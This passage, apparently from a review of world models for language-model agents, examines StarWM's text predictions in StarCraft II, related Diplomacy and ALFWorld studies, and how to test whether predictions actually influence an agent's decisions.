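Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, built StarWM, a world model that reads and writes text. (It is a different system from the Dreamer-style StarWM mentioned in the section on Pong.) They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,407 examples from games between a scripted player and the built-in opponent. Each example pairs an observation and the player's next five seconds of actions with the observation that followed. The agent uses StarWM as follows:

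1. A language model with no special training for the game, the policy, proposes actions.
2. StarWM predicts what the player will observe five seconds later if the agent carries them out.
3. The policy reads the original observation, its proposal and the prediction, then keeps or changes the proposal.

The agent simulates one proposal per decision, whereas MuZero's search compares many. Under the instructions for the third step, the policy should build a depot if predicted unused supply is below 3. It should retreat or reposition its units if they are predicted to die without seriously damaging the enemy.

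With the smaller policy, the loop averages 11.6 seconds per decision, more than twice as long as the period it predicts. The researchers pause the game while the agent decides, so the results don't show how it would perform in real time.

### Accurate about resources, poor on enemy positions

The researchers compared StarWM with a baseline that predicts no change. Lower numbers are better.

| Predicted variable | No change | StarWM |
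|---|---|---|
| Minerals, relative error | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Gas, relative error | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Supply in use, relative error | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Progress of construction and training, percentage points | 24.81 | 0.43 |
| Own units and buildings, position error | 8.37 | 3.46 |
| Enemy units and buildings, position error | 16.13 | 18.09 |
| Health of enemy units, percentage points | 9.15 | 7.90 |

The relative error is the difference between the true and predicted amounts, divided by their average. Predicting 121 minerals when the true number is 100 gives a relative error of 0.19. The position error also includes a penalty for each missing or invented unit or building.

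StarWM's predictions of enemy positions were worse than assuming that nothing would change. The enemy's movements depend on decisions and units that the player can't see, whereas resources follow fixed rules and depend mostly on the player's own actions. Adding two earlier observations to StarWM's input reduced the error only to 17.87.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports a similar problem in Diplomacy, a game of alliances and conquest. When a language model simulated plans without having the other players' moves, it predicted more success than the plans achieved in the real game. Considering more candidate actions raised the predicted gain but not the real one. As with the CEM planners, a larger search favoured actions that the model overrated.

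### Wins, and what produced them

With the larger policy, Qwen3-32B, the full loop won 50%, 40% and 50% of games against three increasingly strong built-in opponents, while the policy alone won 20%, 25% and 20%. Each figure comes from only 20 games. In a larger test against the strongest opponent, the smaller policy, Qwen3-8B, won 23 of 100 games with the loop and 5 of 100 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

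These comparisons don't isolate the prediction, because the loop also gives the policy a second chance to decide and a checklist to follow. An ablation with the smaller policy and the same opponent separates these effects better:

| Setup | Wins in 20 games | Time blocked by lack of supply | Enemy army value destroyed, relative to own losses | Decisions revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose only | 0 | 58.7% | 12.3% | – |
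| Propose and reconsider | 1 | 9.2% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Add predictions from an untrained model | 2 | 10.0% | 14.8% | 26.7% |
| Add predictions from StarWM | 4 | 5.5% | 20.0% | 32.3% |

Reconsidering without a prediction produced most of the improvement in supply. StarWM's predictions seem to have helped further, but 4 wins against 1 in 20 games could easily be chance, and the 100-game test did not include the setup that reconsiders without a prediction.

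The revision rate doesn't show how much predictions affect decisions either, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that it does. The policy revised its decisions slightly more often without any prediction. The predictions may still have changed which decisions it revised.

The ablation removed parts of the loop, not individual predicted variables, so it cannot show whether the predicted supply, minerals or enemy units changed a decision. Of the actions that the larger policy added when revising, 44.9% were to build a supply depot. The policy may have added these because of the predicted supply, but it could also have relied on the current supply, which is in its observation.

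An example in the StarWM paper has the same ambiguity. The policy proposed building a supply depot, and StarWM predicted that minerals would fall to 50 while unused supply stayed at 18. The policy then trained a worker instead. But the current observation also showed 18 unused supply, and the original instructions allowed a new depot only when fewer than 7 remained. The policy could therefore have corrected its mistake by rereading those instructions, without using the prediction.

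### Changing only the prediction

A logged call shows only that the agent had access to a prediction. Measuring the prediction's influence requires the same kind of comparison as measuring a hazard's authority, but here only the prediction changes, and the observation and proposed action stay the same. The test also needs a control with irrelevant text, because almost any change in wording can affect a language model's output.

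*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) reports this kind of test in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. At each of 1,590 decisions, a language model scored four candidate actions, each with a note about its outcome. The researchers changed only the notes. The table shows how much the share of correct choices changed, in percentage points, compared with having no notes.

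| Note | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler text of similar length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| True outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True outcome, with success and failure reversed | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True outcomes, swapped between actions | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| The same model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Altering the outcomes stated in the notes changed the choices, while filler had almost no effect, so the notes' content influenced the decisions. The models' own predictions didn't help with single decisions, mostly because they were wrong or repeated information the model already used. Predictions from a stronger model could help, since Llama gained 5.0 points from Qwen's.

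Over whole tasks, Qwen's own predictions raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as true outcomes did. But when the agent followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was missing about two thirds of the time. Notes that only repeated earlier observations raised success to 87.3%. Consulting a world model can therefore help an agent even when the forecasts are poor, because the notes also remind it of useful facts from its history.

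The same method would work for StarWM, and it would be simpler than editing a latent state because the predictions are text. An experimenter could pause a game before the revision step, change the predicted unused supply from 18 to 2, and check whether the policy adds a depot. Moving an idle worker in the prediction would serve as a control. To test enemy units, the experimenter could add an approaching army to the prediction. The experimenter should also run the supply test without the instruction to build a depot when unused supply is below 3, or it would mainly measure whether the policy follows that instruction.
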